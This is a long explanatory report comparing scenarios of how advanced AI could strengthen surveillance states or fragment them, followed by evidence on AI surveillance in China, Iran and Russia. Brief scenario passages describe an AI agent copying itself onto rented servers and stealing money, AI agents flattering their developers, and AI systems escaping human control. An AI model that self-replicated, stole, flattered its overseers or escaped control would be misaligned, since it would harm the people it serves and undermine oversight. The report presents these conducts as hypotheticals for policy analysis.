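# How advanced AI could reshape states and public information: the competing scenarios compared

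## What holds a state together, and the main scenarios for what AI does to it

A state is the organization that makes laws, collects taxes and claims the sole right to use force in a territory. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human thinking, such as recognizing a face, drafting a contract or planning a task. Writers on AI and politics mostly agree that AI will change how states govern, but disagree about how. Some expect surveillance states, which use AI to watch their whole population and stop opposition before it can organize. Others expect fragmentation, in which real governing power passes from nation-states to cities, companies, armed groups or other small units. Some also worry about a degraded information environment, in which people can no longer easily find out what is true or agree on basic facts. And some think free societies can adapt,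 provided their governments change fast enough.

Writers often derive these seemingly opposite outcomes from the same technology. A camera network that recognizes every passer-by is useful both to a secret police force and to a gated neighborhood that would rather not depend on the police. To judge the predictions, it helps to start with what a state needs to function.

### Four supports of the modern state

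Four things hold a modern state together: it can monitor people using few resources, it has a monopoly on force, it depends on its citizens' work and taxes, and its citizens share roughly the same set of facts. Other lists are possible, but most arguments about AI and the state concern one of these four.

Monitoring comes first because many other state functions depend on it. A government cannot tax income it doesn't know about. It must also monitor its own staff, since a customs officer far from the capital can pocket the duties. AI could make this monitoring far cheaper. Software can already identify people by their walk and recover keystrokes from the sound of typing, as Samuel Hammond noted in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation.

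A monopoly on force means no gang, militia or private army inside a country can beat the state's police and soldiers. AI could strengthen that monopoly by giving the state automated weapons, or break it by letting a handful of people do damage that once took an army.

Rulers also depend on people to work, pay taxes and staff the offices, and those people have some power over whoever governs because they can strike, evade or refuse. AI could weaken that power by doing the work itself. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay, argues that taxes from a broad labor base may come to matter less than control over automated infrastructure, and that rulers may find mass protests fairly easy to ignore. Hammond argues instead that the same shift leaves governments with less tax revenue, as income moves from labor to capital and AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs harder to audit. Automation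 could therefore make a government less dependent on its citizens or leave it short of money. Which one happens depends a good deal on whether the government can tax or own the machines.

Shared facts are the least visible of the things that hold a state together. Courts, elections and budget negotiations all depend on people accepting roughly the same account of what happened. AI could flood public discussion with synthetic text, sound and video until that common account breaks down, which Hammond expected within a few years of 2023. His precedent is the English Civil War, which broke out as printing took off. When Parliament's control of the press all but collapsed in 1643, religious and political dissenters could find one another far more easily. Printing was already two centuries old, though, and Hammond grants that the war had many causes.

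### Why states are the size they are

Hammond's predictions rest on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase asked why companies exist when their owners could buy every service from contractors. His answer was transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. When these are high, a company does better to hire people and supervise them directly.

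Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. A factory and its neighbors could in principle bargain over how much smoke is acceptable, but thousands of people would have to negotiate, so a pollution tax has lower transaction costs. Defense poses a related problem for small independent jurisdictions, because a stronger neighbor can conquer them unless they merge or form alliances. Hammond thinks this is roughly how Europe's principalities became nation-states. A technology that changes transaction costs should therefore also change how large governments are and what they do. But this argument can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact, so it needs to be tested on a case where someone can measure the costs.

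In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) studied the spread of the US federal government between 1817 and 1905. State capacity is a government's ability to collect taxes, enforce laws and carry out its decisions. In the early nineteenth century the federal government had little of it. It employed few officers in few places and hired through patronage, because superiors who could not check on distant subordinates wanted people they already trusted. By the end of the century the government was larger, its workforce was more stable and personal connections counted for less. Mastrorocco and Teso asked whether easier supervision helped to cause the change.

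Mastrorocco and Teso used federal personnel records to work out where each employee served. Their dataset has about a million employee-year observations, according to their project page. They then calculated the travel time between Washington and every county for each decade from 1820 to 1900. As the railroads grew, travel times fell and remote offices became easier to monitor.

Railroad companies laid track where the economy was growing, and a growing county might have gained federal offices even without faster travel to Washington. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore compared counties that had similar railroad building on their own land and similar gains in access to markets, but different changes in travel time to Washington. These differences come largely from track laid elsewhere. When they repeated the analysis with travel times to other large cities, they found no effect on federal presence,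 which suggests that the link to the capital was what mattered.

If travel times had stayed fixed through the century, the share of counties with a federal presence would have been an estimated 7.3 percentage points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points lower in 1900. The second figure equals 24 percent of the share observed in 1905, so about 60 percent of counties had a federal presence by then. Railroads account for a substantial part of the government's reach, but most of it had other causes.

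Several details suggest that supervision was the reason. The effect was stronger for jobs in which officials had more room to cheat, and it came mainly from the tax bureaus. In counties with faster connections, staff turnover was lower and fewer people in the same office shared a surname, a rough sign of less family hiring. Most tellingly, although Washington employed fewer people born in the South after the Civil War, presumably because it distrusted them, it employed more of them in counties it could reach quickly. There was no such pattern before the war.

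Another explanation, which doesn't involve distrust, is that faster communication may have let managers in Washington solve problems that local officials could not. Mastrorocco and Teso accept that this could explain some of the growth. But they also found that, among counties with workforces of the same size, better-connected ones were more likely to have officials with managerial duties, whereas this explanation predicts that decisions would move toward the center.

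Hammond relied on this research in 2023, when it was still a working paper. That version of *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* used the spread of both railroads and telegraph lines, and Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* describes the research the same way. The final version bases its causal estimates on railroads. This change matters a little for the comparison with AI, because the telegraph, which carried only information, is the closer analogy, and the evidence for its effects is now weaker than the evidence for those of railroads.

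A bigger limitation is that Mastrorocco and Teso studied a government supervising its own employees, not the public, and that government held elections throughout. Their result supports the claim that cheaper monitoring lets a state govern more places with less reliance on cronies, but not the claim that it produces tyranny. It also doesn't settle whether AI would make governments bigger. Hammond is unsure about this. Regulators might write extremely detailed rules for things they could never see before, or their offices might shrink as software checks compliance automatically.

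### The narrow corridor

A capable state can protect its people or oppress them. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the range in which state and society are each strong enough to check the other. The state becomes despotic when society is too weak to check it, and a state that is itself too weak cannot protect its people.

Hammond illustrates the corridor with Switzerland and Afghanistan, two mountainous countries where people have strong local loyalties. Switzerland divides power among 26 cantons, which makes it one of the most decentralized countries in the world, and it regularly tops rankings of freedom and human development. In Afghanistan, insurgents shelter in the hills, and clan networks hinder laws that treat everyone alike. The central state is weak, organized violence is a constant threat, and the Taliban found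 their opening by supplying order when nobody else could. Hammond argues that weakening the central government does not by itself make people free. Swiss decentralization works because strong institutions hold the cantons together. He adds that modern individual rights appeared only after centralized states had formed.

Two countries cannot prove a theory, and these two also differ in wealth and in how often foreign armies have invaded them. The corridor is also hard to use for prediction, because nobody has defined its edges in a way that would let us measure how close a country is to leaving it. Still, it makes clear that a free society can be lost in two ways, and that a remedy for one can cause the other.

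*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The paper borrows the term "Leviathan", the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's word for a state powerful enough to stop its subjects from fighting one another. AGI could push a country toward a "despotic Leviathan" by improving surveillance and control. It could also produce an "absent Leviathan" if people stop regarding the state as legitimate while private groups with AGI grow stronger.

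The direction a country takes may depend on the limits its government already accepts. Hammond imagines that AI yields an almost perfect lie detector. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects the accused from having to incriminate themselves, so prosecutors could not simply use it. Most private organizations face no such limit. A federal law stops employers from demanding polygraph tests, but it would be very hard to enforce once a hidden recording of an employee's face was enough to detect a lie. The most intrusive monitoring would then move into private hands, and since businesses also adopt AI faster than public agencies, liberal governments would lose power relative to the rest of society. China's leaders, by contrast, tightened their control of the internet after studying the Arab Spring, the revolts that protesters across the Arab world organized partly online. By 2023 Chinese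 regulators had drafted rules requiring user verification and security reviews for systems like ChatGPT.

The resulting forecast, that democracies will weaken and autocracies will tighten control, is probably too simple. Constitutional limits hold only as long as governments respect them, and Hammond expects any government that sees AI as a threat to its sovereignty to be tempted to clamp down.

### The x-ray glasses

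Hammond's best-known illustration of the problem is a thought experiment in which everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that let the wearer see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. The glasses have good uses, such as spotting a tumor in a friend's neck. But they also destroy privacy overnight, without anyone picking a lock or stealing a password, because people designed their homes and clothes to block only visible light.

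Hammond sees three ways to respond. People can change their norms and stop minding. They can adapt physically, with lead underwear and shielded walls. Or the state can ban or license the glasses, which requires an apparatus to inspect everyone's eyewear and punish offenders. He rules out a voluntary agreement to leave the glasses at home because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do, so everyone ends up with them, including people who would have preferred a world without them.

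The second and third responses lead to the two exits from the corridor. A state that polices the glasses has to watch everyone. If people rely on shielding instead, they will want to spend their time in places that control who and what comes in. Hammond's model for such a place is the airport, where travelers accept searches and face scans as a condition of entry. He expects more shared spaces to become small surveillance states like this, which people join by choice.

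Hammond's precedent is the reaction to September 11, 2001, when 19 men killed nearly 3,000 people. Americans responded in all three ways at once: they fortified airports, passed new surveillance laws and got used to both. Hammond thinks they overreacted. He cites an estimate that fear of flying led to about 1,600 additional road deaths over the following year, and he notes that the security measures outlasted the fear. The case shows how a few attackers can change the rules for everyone, but it is evidence for only one side of his "knife edge". The American state gained power, and nothing in the episode resembles the collapse he puts on the other side.

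### Three sets of scenarios

Much depends on who will be able to build and run the most capable systems. Compute, the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI, is expensive. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes enormous amounts of it, only a few companies and governments will be able to build it. Open-weight models spread access more widely, because anyone can download and run their files, and nobody can recall the copies. Writers define AGI differently. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it more loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. AI could meet the second definition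 well before the first.

Hammond's series ends in the 2040s with three types of country: police states on the Chinese model and monarchies like those of the Gulf; failed states; and high-tech open societies whose governments run on AI, much as Estonia's already runs on digital services. In his scenario, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbors. If Washington hardly reforms, the United States would count as a failed state except for scattered small jurisdictions, some of them flourishing. For Hammond, the deciding factor is how quickly government institutions change compared with the technology. He expects countries with high public trust and ministries that can reorganize themselves to do better than countries where every reform has to get past courts, legislators and unions.

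Pavel and colleagues instead ask which countries gain power. They cross two kinds of AGI development, centralized under one leading actor or decentralized among several, with four geopolitical outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development. The assumptions that separate the eight resulting scenarios are more informative than the grid itself. Many actors try to build AGI in both "Cold War 2" and "The Wild Frontier," but the scenarios differ on how expensive it is. In "Cold War 2" it stays so expensive that only large firms and states succeed, and the United States and China settle into rivalry. In "The Wild Frontier" it becomes cheap, and governments exhaust themselves dealing with companies, criminals and political radicals who all have it.

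The scenarios also differ in the offense-defense balance, which is how many resources a successful attack takes compared with defending against it. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones, so the democracies can let the technology spread among themselves. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding security holes in software than at fixing them, and the US government takes direct control of development.

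"Authoritarian Advantage" comes closest to the surveillance state. In this scenario, AGI repairs old weaknesses of dictatorship by letting rulers identify dissidents with near-perfect accuracy and by giving them honest advice, which dictators rarely get because subordinates are afraid to bring bad news. Pavel and colleagues presume that an AGI adviser would be loyal and truthful, but this assumption is shaky. Developers train AI partly by rewarding answers that people like, and a regime that punishes bad news could easily train its AI to flatter. In another group's scenario, AI agents learn to tell their own developers what they want to hear.

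That story appears in *The future of AI*, the web edition of a study by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full narratives. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In "Plateau", AI stays useful but narrow. In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate. In "Diplomacy", governments have taken only first steps toward cooperation by late 2027, when an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000. The scare pushes them to go much further. In "Arms race", the United States and China pour state resources into rival projects. In "Take-off", AI systems take over their own development and improve faster than people can follow.

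Each scenario has two endings, and small differences determine which one happens. In one ending of "Big AI", a European company trains a competitive model, so the American firms have to behave well or risk losing customers. In the other, there is no serious alternative, so Europe is in a weaker bargaining position and the firms can threaten to pull out unless it relaxes its rules.

The sets overlap only in part. The table pairs scenarios by what happens to states.

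| What happens | Hammond | Pavel and colleagues | Özcan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| States watch and control their whole population | Police state or Gulf-style monarchy | Authoritarian Advantage | No direct match |
| Governing power passes to companies or small groups | Failed state | The Wild Frontier | Partly: Big AI ("Silicon blackmail"), Plateau ("Decentralised mayhem") |
| Open societies adapt | High-tech open society | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Plateau ("A bright winter"), Diplomacy ("Licensed utopia") |
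| The United States leads | No direct match | The New '90s | Partly: Big AI ("The agent economy") |
| Great powers race or fight | No direct match | Cold War 2, Mushroom Cloud Computing | Arms race |
| Governments hold AI back | No direct match | The Corked Bottle | Diplomacy ("Unstable pause") |
| AI systems escape human control | No direct match | The AGI Coup | Take-off ("Loss of control") |

Some of these pairings are rough. Hammond describes a failed state, whereas in "Decentralised mayhem" states grow in response to criminals with open-weight models, who cripple city governments, and to eroding trust in digital news. The European Union, for example, turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. A degraded information environment has no row because it isn't a separate scenario in any of the sources. It is part of Hammond's path to fragmentation and of "Authoritarian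 Advantage", where disinformation weakens the United States while China gains.

Pavel and colleagues, like Özcan and colleagues, use "centralized" to describe the development of AI, not political power. A single company or country could lead the field while citizens stay free, as in "The New '90s", and a dictator could run a surveillance state on open-weight models that someone else built.

### What the scenarios are for

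None of these scenarios is a forecast. Hammond calls his path "informed speculation" and recommends it for scenario planning. Pavel and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not meant to be predictions", and they chose them for the size of their consequences, including some they consider unlikely. In 26 interviews, AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers responded to an earlier, smaller set of drafts, one of which was a "neomedieval" world of weakened states. Pavel and colleagues then reworked the drafts into the final eight, so the scenarios are not a poll of expert opinion. The team also warns that most interviewees were AI specialists, which may have tilted the scenarios toward technical questions.

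The method behind the European set shows why the odds of an outcome can't be estimated by counting the scenarios that include it. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. One question was whether at least one powerful open-weight model is publicly available, with "powerful" defined as trained using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. The researchers then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. They left out a future with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because futures with misuse are more useful to officials preparing for trouble, even though they did not think the omitted future was unlikely. The set is therefore deliberately weighted toward trouble.

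Scenarios can also become outdated. The Centre finalised its content in April 2025, and in its "Plateau" scenario progress levels off by late 2026. In August 2026, CNAS described AI systems as still advancing at a steady pace, which is evidence against that timetable.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers five more scenarios that officials can use to test policies. It cautions that they are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will contain elements of each and may pass from one to another. This applies to all the other sets of scenarios too, including Hammond's three types of country. A government could watch its capital closely, leave the provinces to private security firms and lose the public's trust in both places.

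## How AI surveillance works and how well it prevents revolt

Monitoring is the part of the surveillance-state scenario that researchers can already test, because several governments now use AI to watch their people. To stop opposition before it can organize, a state has to collect data, identify the people in it, predict which of them are dangerous and act on those predictions. It also benefits if everyone else behaves because they expect to be watched. AI is much better at some of these steps than at others.

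### From collecting data to self-censorship

Most of the data come from services that people can't easily do without. Anyone in Iran who wants mobile service must register the identification numbers of their phone and SIM card, according to The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026). Since about 2019, a central digital ID has linked each person's legal identity to their online activity. The government blocks Instagram, Telegram and WhatsApp, which pushes people toward Iranian services that it can monitor more easily. Security cameras across the country, including privately owned ones, send the government a live feed.

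Governments also reuse data that people gave for other reasons. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China. Moscow introduced one of them, Sfera, so that metro passengers could pay with their faces, but it also draws on passport and local government databases. In Xinjiang, a region of western China, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The platform pools medical, biometric, utility, location and phone data, and links to databases of second-hand cars.

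The next step is to identify the people in the data. Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of measurements and looks for the closest match in a database. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) shows from leaked contracts that Iranian authorities secretly bought FindFace, a Russian facial recognition program, in 2019. One license from 2020 cost about €80,000. It covered searches of recorded images and video in under three seconds, for up to 100 million faces, more than Iran's population of about 90 million. The program can also map a person's friends and relatives from the people who appear alongside them.

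Searching recordings may be more useful to a police force than live recognition. Officers can identify people afterward and arrest them at home once the streets are quiet, instead of making arrests in the middle of a hostile crowd.

FindFace's manufacturer advertises a "98% probability" of a correct match. If that means two wrong names for every hundred faces, a search of video showing 50,000 protesters would misidentify about 1,000 of them. The error rate could be higher in practice, because street footage is usually worse than the images in a sales demonstration. After the protests of January 2026, Iranians reported that facial recognition and location data had led the authorities to the wrong people.

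*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI can confirm the identity of someone the police already suspect, but is far less reliable at predicting which few of millions of ordinary citizens might cause trouble. Even the Xinjiang platform, despite all its data, seems to do little prediction. Investigators cited by Sania and colleagues found that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined whom the police detained. Some of the warning signs were arbitrary, such as changes in facial expression.

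Language models could improve prediction by reading people's messages. Facial recognition can show that a woman was in a square at noon, but not whether she was protesting or buying bread. Her messages might show which, but until recently no state could read everyone's messages. If each of Iran's 90 million people sent 20 messages a day and one analyst could read 10,000 a day, reading everything would take 180,000 analysts. A language model can do that reading and summarize a month of someone's conversations in a paragraph for a police officer. It may also infer from context that a new nickname refers to the president, which a filter for banned words would miss.

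Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes internal minutes and progress reports from Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company. The company's research teams explored how language models could combine location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of people it called "harmful", and predict what those people would do next and with whom. These research plans are a long way from a system that makes such predictions correctly.

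Once a state has a list of names, it can easily punish many more people than it has room to jail. Iran has suspended the SIM cards of people who posted about the protests, and some of those it warned by phone also had their banking services interrupted. Its Nazer app lets police and approved civilians report cars carrying women with uncovered hair. The Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran's High-Tech War on Women* explains that the system then automatically texts the car's owner, who faces a fine or the loss of the car. A state can also use the list to make arrests. By 2022, Moscow police had detained 141 people for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Some former protesters reported that police arrested them just before major holidays, when nobody had yet planned a demonstration.

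The last step is self-censorship, which doesn't require the technology to work well. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could look into any cell at any moment. Prisoners would behave because they could never be sure they weren't being watched. When protests began in Iran in December 2025, some people received texts telling them that the authorities had noted their presence at "illegal gatherings". Researchers think the government probably found them through their phones' location data. Recipients couldn't tell how much else the government knew. Experts cited in Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* were unsure how well Iranian police could use facial recognition, but noted that the technology served to scare people into compliance.

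Self-censorship makes it harder for the ruler to know what people think, though. Frightened people pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". A regime that advertises its surveillance gets more obedience, but some of the data it collects is less reliable than if people didn't know they were being watched.

### Evidence from Chinese cities

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from facial recognition in China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 unrest events between 2014 and 2020 and identified contracts with facial-recognition companies among 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They could then compare unrest and police purchases in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and its surroundings.

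They found that police buy more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

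This makes it difficult to measure whether AI prevents unrest. If restless places buy the most AI, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police can't control. Conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility help predict whether people in one prefecture will protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers used an algorithm to choose the combinations of weather measures that best predicted unrest. They then checked if weather that favored unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more AI.

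A one-standard-deviation increase in a prefecture's stock of police AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by a quarter. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the same increase in the combined stock cut the effect by half. Cameras alone had no measurable effect, presumably because someone still had to identify the people in the pictures. AI bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, which counts against the idea that well-run cities buy more technology and have less unrest for other reasons.

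A weakness of the weather method is that the purchases are not random, even though the weather is close to it, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues checked two candidates, past unrest and police hiring, and neither explained it. The estimate is also imprecise. Judging by the published standard errors, the true reduction from AI alone could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

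The study's definition of unrest matters more for predictions about revolt. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. Most of the events concerned local matters that Chinese censors generally leave alone. The study therefore shows that AI can reduce the number of local incidents in a country whose government was not close to falling. Beraja and colleagues say they don't consider AI the main source of China's political stability. Their contract data also end in 2019, before language models could do any of the reading described above.

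A more recent study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, reached similar conclusions from different data. It used software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to how many protests a city had.

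The street-level data help explain why. In the most heavily watched places, cameras suppressed protest within about 200 meters. Some protesters apparently moved to between 200 and 400 meters away, and beyond that the cameras had no effect. Facial recognition is harder to evade by moving, because it lets police identify organizers and visit them before the next protest grows. This explanation fits the evidence, but the study reports an association, and cities that buy facial recognition may also police protest more aggressively in other ways.

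Both studies suggest that AI surveillance does more than frighten people, and that its effect comes mainly from identifying them. Neither tests whether a government can predict who will become a threat before they have done anything.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this kind of prediction has a built-in limit, which they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A prediction system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the police act. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer real opponents (false negatives) but flags more innocent people as threats (false positives), and a higher threshold does the reverse.

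False alarms are a worse problem when real threats are rare. Suppose a test is 99 percent accurate, meaning that it flags 99 percent of threats and clears 99 percent of innocent people. In a population of one million with ten real threats, it will catch about ten threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people (1 percent of the other 999,990). Only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a real threat.

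The reason is the base rate, which is how common something is in a population. With a hundred real threats per million people instead of ten, about one in a hundred flagged people would be a threat. In a country with Iran's population, the same test would flag 900,000 innocent people.

The government could have officers check every name, but that would lose much of the speed and savings that made AI attractive. It could ignore most of the alerts, but then it would get little use from the system. Or it could act on all of them and anger many people who had done nothing wrong.

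How much false positives matter depends on what the state does to the people it flags. Sending 10,000 warning texts takes almost no effort, while interrogating 10,000 people occupies a police force for months. Some regimes also tolerate huge numbers of false positives. In Xinjiang, the authorities combined very detailed data with crude rules and carried out mass detentions. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect wrongful punishment to build up anger until it threatens the regime. That seems more likely when anyone could be next than when the state targets a minority and most of the population feels safe.

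The dilemma also matters less once people are in the street. When someone is filmed at a demonstration, the police no longer have to find a rare threat among a million people and only need a name. Low base rates are therefore much less of an obstacle to punishing protesters than to preventing the first protest.

### Whether better AI would solve the problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian say future systems won't escape the dilemma: "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." This claim is too strong, because the arithmetic depends on the error rate, which a state can lower by checking people more than once.

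Suppose the system runs a second test on everyone it has flagged, and then a third on those the second test also flags. Each test is again 99 percent accurate both ways, and its errors are independent of the others'. The table shows this report's own calculation of the results, which is not part of the article.

| Tests a person must fail | Innocent people still flagged | Real threats still flagged |
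|---|---|---|
| One | About 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Two | About 100 | 9.8 |
| Three | About 1 | 9.7 |

Each extra test removes 99 percent of the remaining false alarms and loses only 1 percent of the real threats. After three tests, most people on the list are real threats. If AI could test people this accurately, the state would no longer have to choose between punishing thousands of innocent people and missing its opponents.

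The weak point is the assumption that the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. In practice the same facts can mislead every test. A lawyer who defends dissidents talks to them, visits the places they visit and encrypts messages for the same reasons they do. Phone records, cameras and a language model reading those messages could all be accurate and still lead to the same wrong conclusion. Errors in shared records cause the same problem. Sania and colleagues note that police databases in the United States are often out of date or wrong, and every system that relies on such a database inherits its mistakes.

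A small amount of this spoils the result. If one in ten of the 10,000 false alarms comes from something that would trigger any test, about 1,090 innocent people remain on the list after the second test instead of 100, and about 1,001 remain after the third instead of one. More tests of the same kind won't clear those 1,000 people.

Human reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. If they check a machine's output only superficially, they mostly repeat its errors. The Israeli military has used an AI system called Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. The military said that analysts verified each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male.

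A regime would also struggle to confirm the 99 percent accuracy assumed in the example. With only ten real threats in a million people, it has few examples for training or testing the software. If the police arrest someone who would never have done anything, no later event proves them wrong.

As AI surveillance improves, people also change their behavior to avoid it. They wear masks, invent slang, leave their phones at home and talk in person. During China's protests of November 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to remove. Hong Kong's protesters used umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras. A model trained on last year's behavior becomes less accurate as people learn what it detects.

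Language models may shorten this lag, since they need less retraining to understand a new code word, but they can't read a conversation that nobody recorded. The organizers whom the regime most wants to find also have the strongest reasons to take precautions. A careful organizer could pass all three tests for the same reason, so the 9.7 in the table is optimistic too.

The third difficulty is false reporting by the state's own officials. Dictators have always had poor information about their subjects, partly because citizens hide their opinions and subordinates withhold what they know. A local official whose superiors demand stability may leave incidents out of the records, or may exaggerate threats to look hardworking if they demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how well the systems work.

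AI could get around some of this, because a central government that reads people's messages directly doesn't have to rely on the county police chief to report that people there are angry. But it still needs local officials to say which arrests were justified and to enter much of the data. Their distortions may also be harder to notice in a risk score than in a written report, because readers of the report at least know who wrote it.

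Of the three difficulties, better AI can help most with the rarity of threats. Correlated errors may shrink as systems draw on more varied data, but they are unlikely to disappear. Evasion and false reporting will continue as long as people have reasons to hide things from the state.

### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's pandemic controls as their main example. Under the "zero covid" policy, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code. The color could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. The system wrongly gave some people red codes and sent them into quarantine, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

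In 2022 a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province. When depositors tried to travel there to protest, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Anyone relying on the health data would have mistaken people furious about their savings for infection risks.

Anger at the lockdowns became public in October 2022, when banners denouncing the country's "dictator" appeared on a Beijing bridge. The blank-paper protests spread through several cities the following month, and on December 7 the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which the regime tightens control until the backlash becomes dangerous, then suddenly loosens it.

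The example fits the name imperfectly. Health codes were meant to predict infection, not disloyalty, and the software in Henan made no error, since officials abused it on purpose. Economic strain also pushed the government to reopen. While the government lifted the health rules, police detained or pressured some of the protesters, so surveillance continued after the policy had failed. The episode is good evidence that officials will corrupt a system they control and that people resent arbitrary restrictions, but it is much weaker evidence of how well AI can predict dissent.

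### Iran's uprising of January 2026

Iran is a harder test, because its government faced something close to a revolt. It had spent years building the surveillance system described above, and had used cameras to enforce its dress code for women since the protests of 2022. Many women still uncovered their hair. In late December 2025, protests over the cost of living began at Tehran's Grand Bazaar, then spread across the country and peaked on January 8 and 9. Anastasopoulos and Lian put the turnout in the millions, across all 31 provinces. Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) puts it in the tens of thousands. By either estimate, surveillance had failed to prevent a nationwide uprising.

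The government stopped it with older methods. It imposed a near-total internet shutdown from January 8, according to ARTICLE 19's *Iran* (2026). The shutdown kept protesters from communicating, but it must also have cut off much of the online activity that the security services monitor. Security forces then fired on the crowds. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* gives about 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January. It also cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by January 28 and was investigating 17,091 more. Other estimates exceed 30,000. The bulletin records only one protest from January 14 to 28.

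Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence, not technology. This is right about January, but it leaves out how the authorities used AI surveillance afterward. They used facial recognition and phone data to find people who had gone home, then detained those they believed had attended the protests and interrogated them for hours. The same news agency counted 42,324 arrests by January 28. By mid-February the judiciary had referred more than 10,500 people for prosecution, according to HRANA, an Iranian human rights group.

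It isn't clear how many of these arrests depended on AI. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who studied the leaked FindFace documents, believes that the authorities used the program during the uprising, but Abdelilah and Métézeau note that nobody can verify this on the ground. Police can also find protesters through informers, confiscated phones and confessions under torture.

By October 2026 Reuters had interviewed more than 75 people, including human rights experts and lawyers, and described Iran's fiercest repression in decades. Many Iranians said people who might have protested were paralyzed with fear. State media were also showing forced confessions and announcing executions, so it is hard to say how much of the fear came from cameras. But an execution frightens people more if they believe the state can find anyone who was in the crowd. Mass violence and AI may therefore strengthen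 each other, because violence drives protesters off the streets and identification leaves them unsure whether they have escaped.

Even so, the protests have continued. Vilches Arguello (2026), in *Iran's new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown*, reports about 80 a month since the April 2026 ceasefire in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, and as many as 130 in September. In November more than 1,000 people marched in the western city of Abdanan and chanted "Death to the dictator". These protests are scattered, and none has come near the scale of January's. Repression has so far kept them from merging into a larger movement, at least while memories of the killings are fresh. Whether a regime can do this indefinitely also depends on how many soldiers and taxpayers it needs.

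Iran's rulers don't seem to think software is enough. On November 23, 2026, they launched an AI platform that maps neighborhoods, identifies influential residents and coordinates social services through mosques and the Basij, a nationwide paramilitary force. Officials describe it as a way to deliver aid, but experts cited by Vilches Arguello warn that it could become a neighborhood intelligence network. Six days later, the Basij and the police signed an agreement to cooperate more closely on intelligence, according to Al-Mustafa's *The role of Basij in suppressing popular discontent in Iran*.

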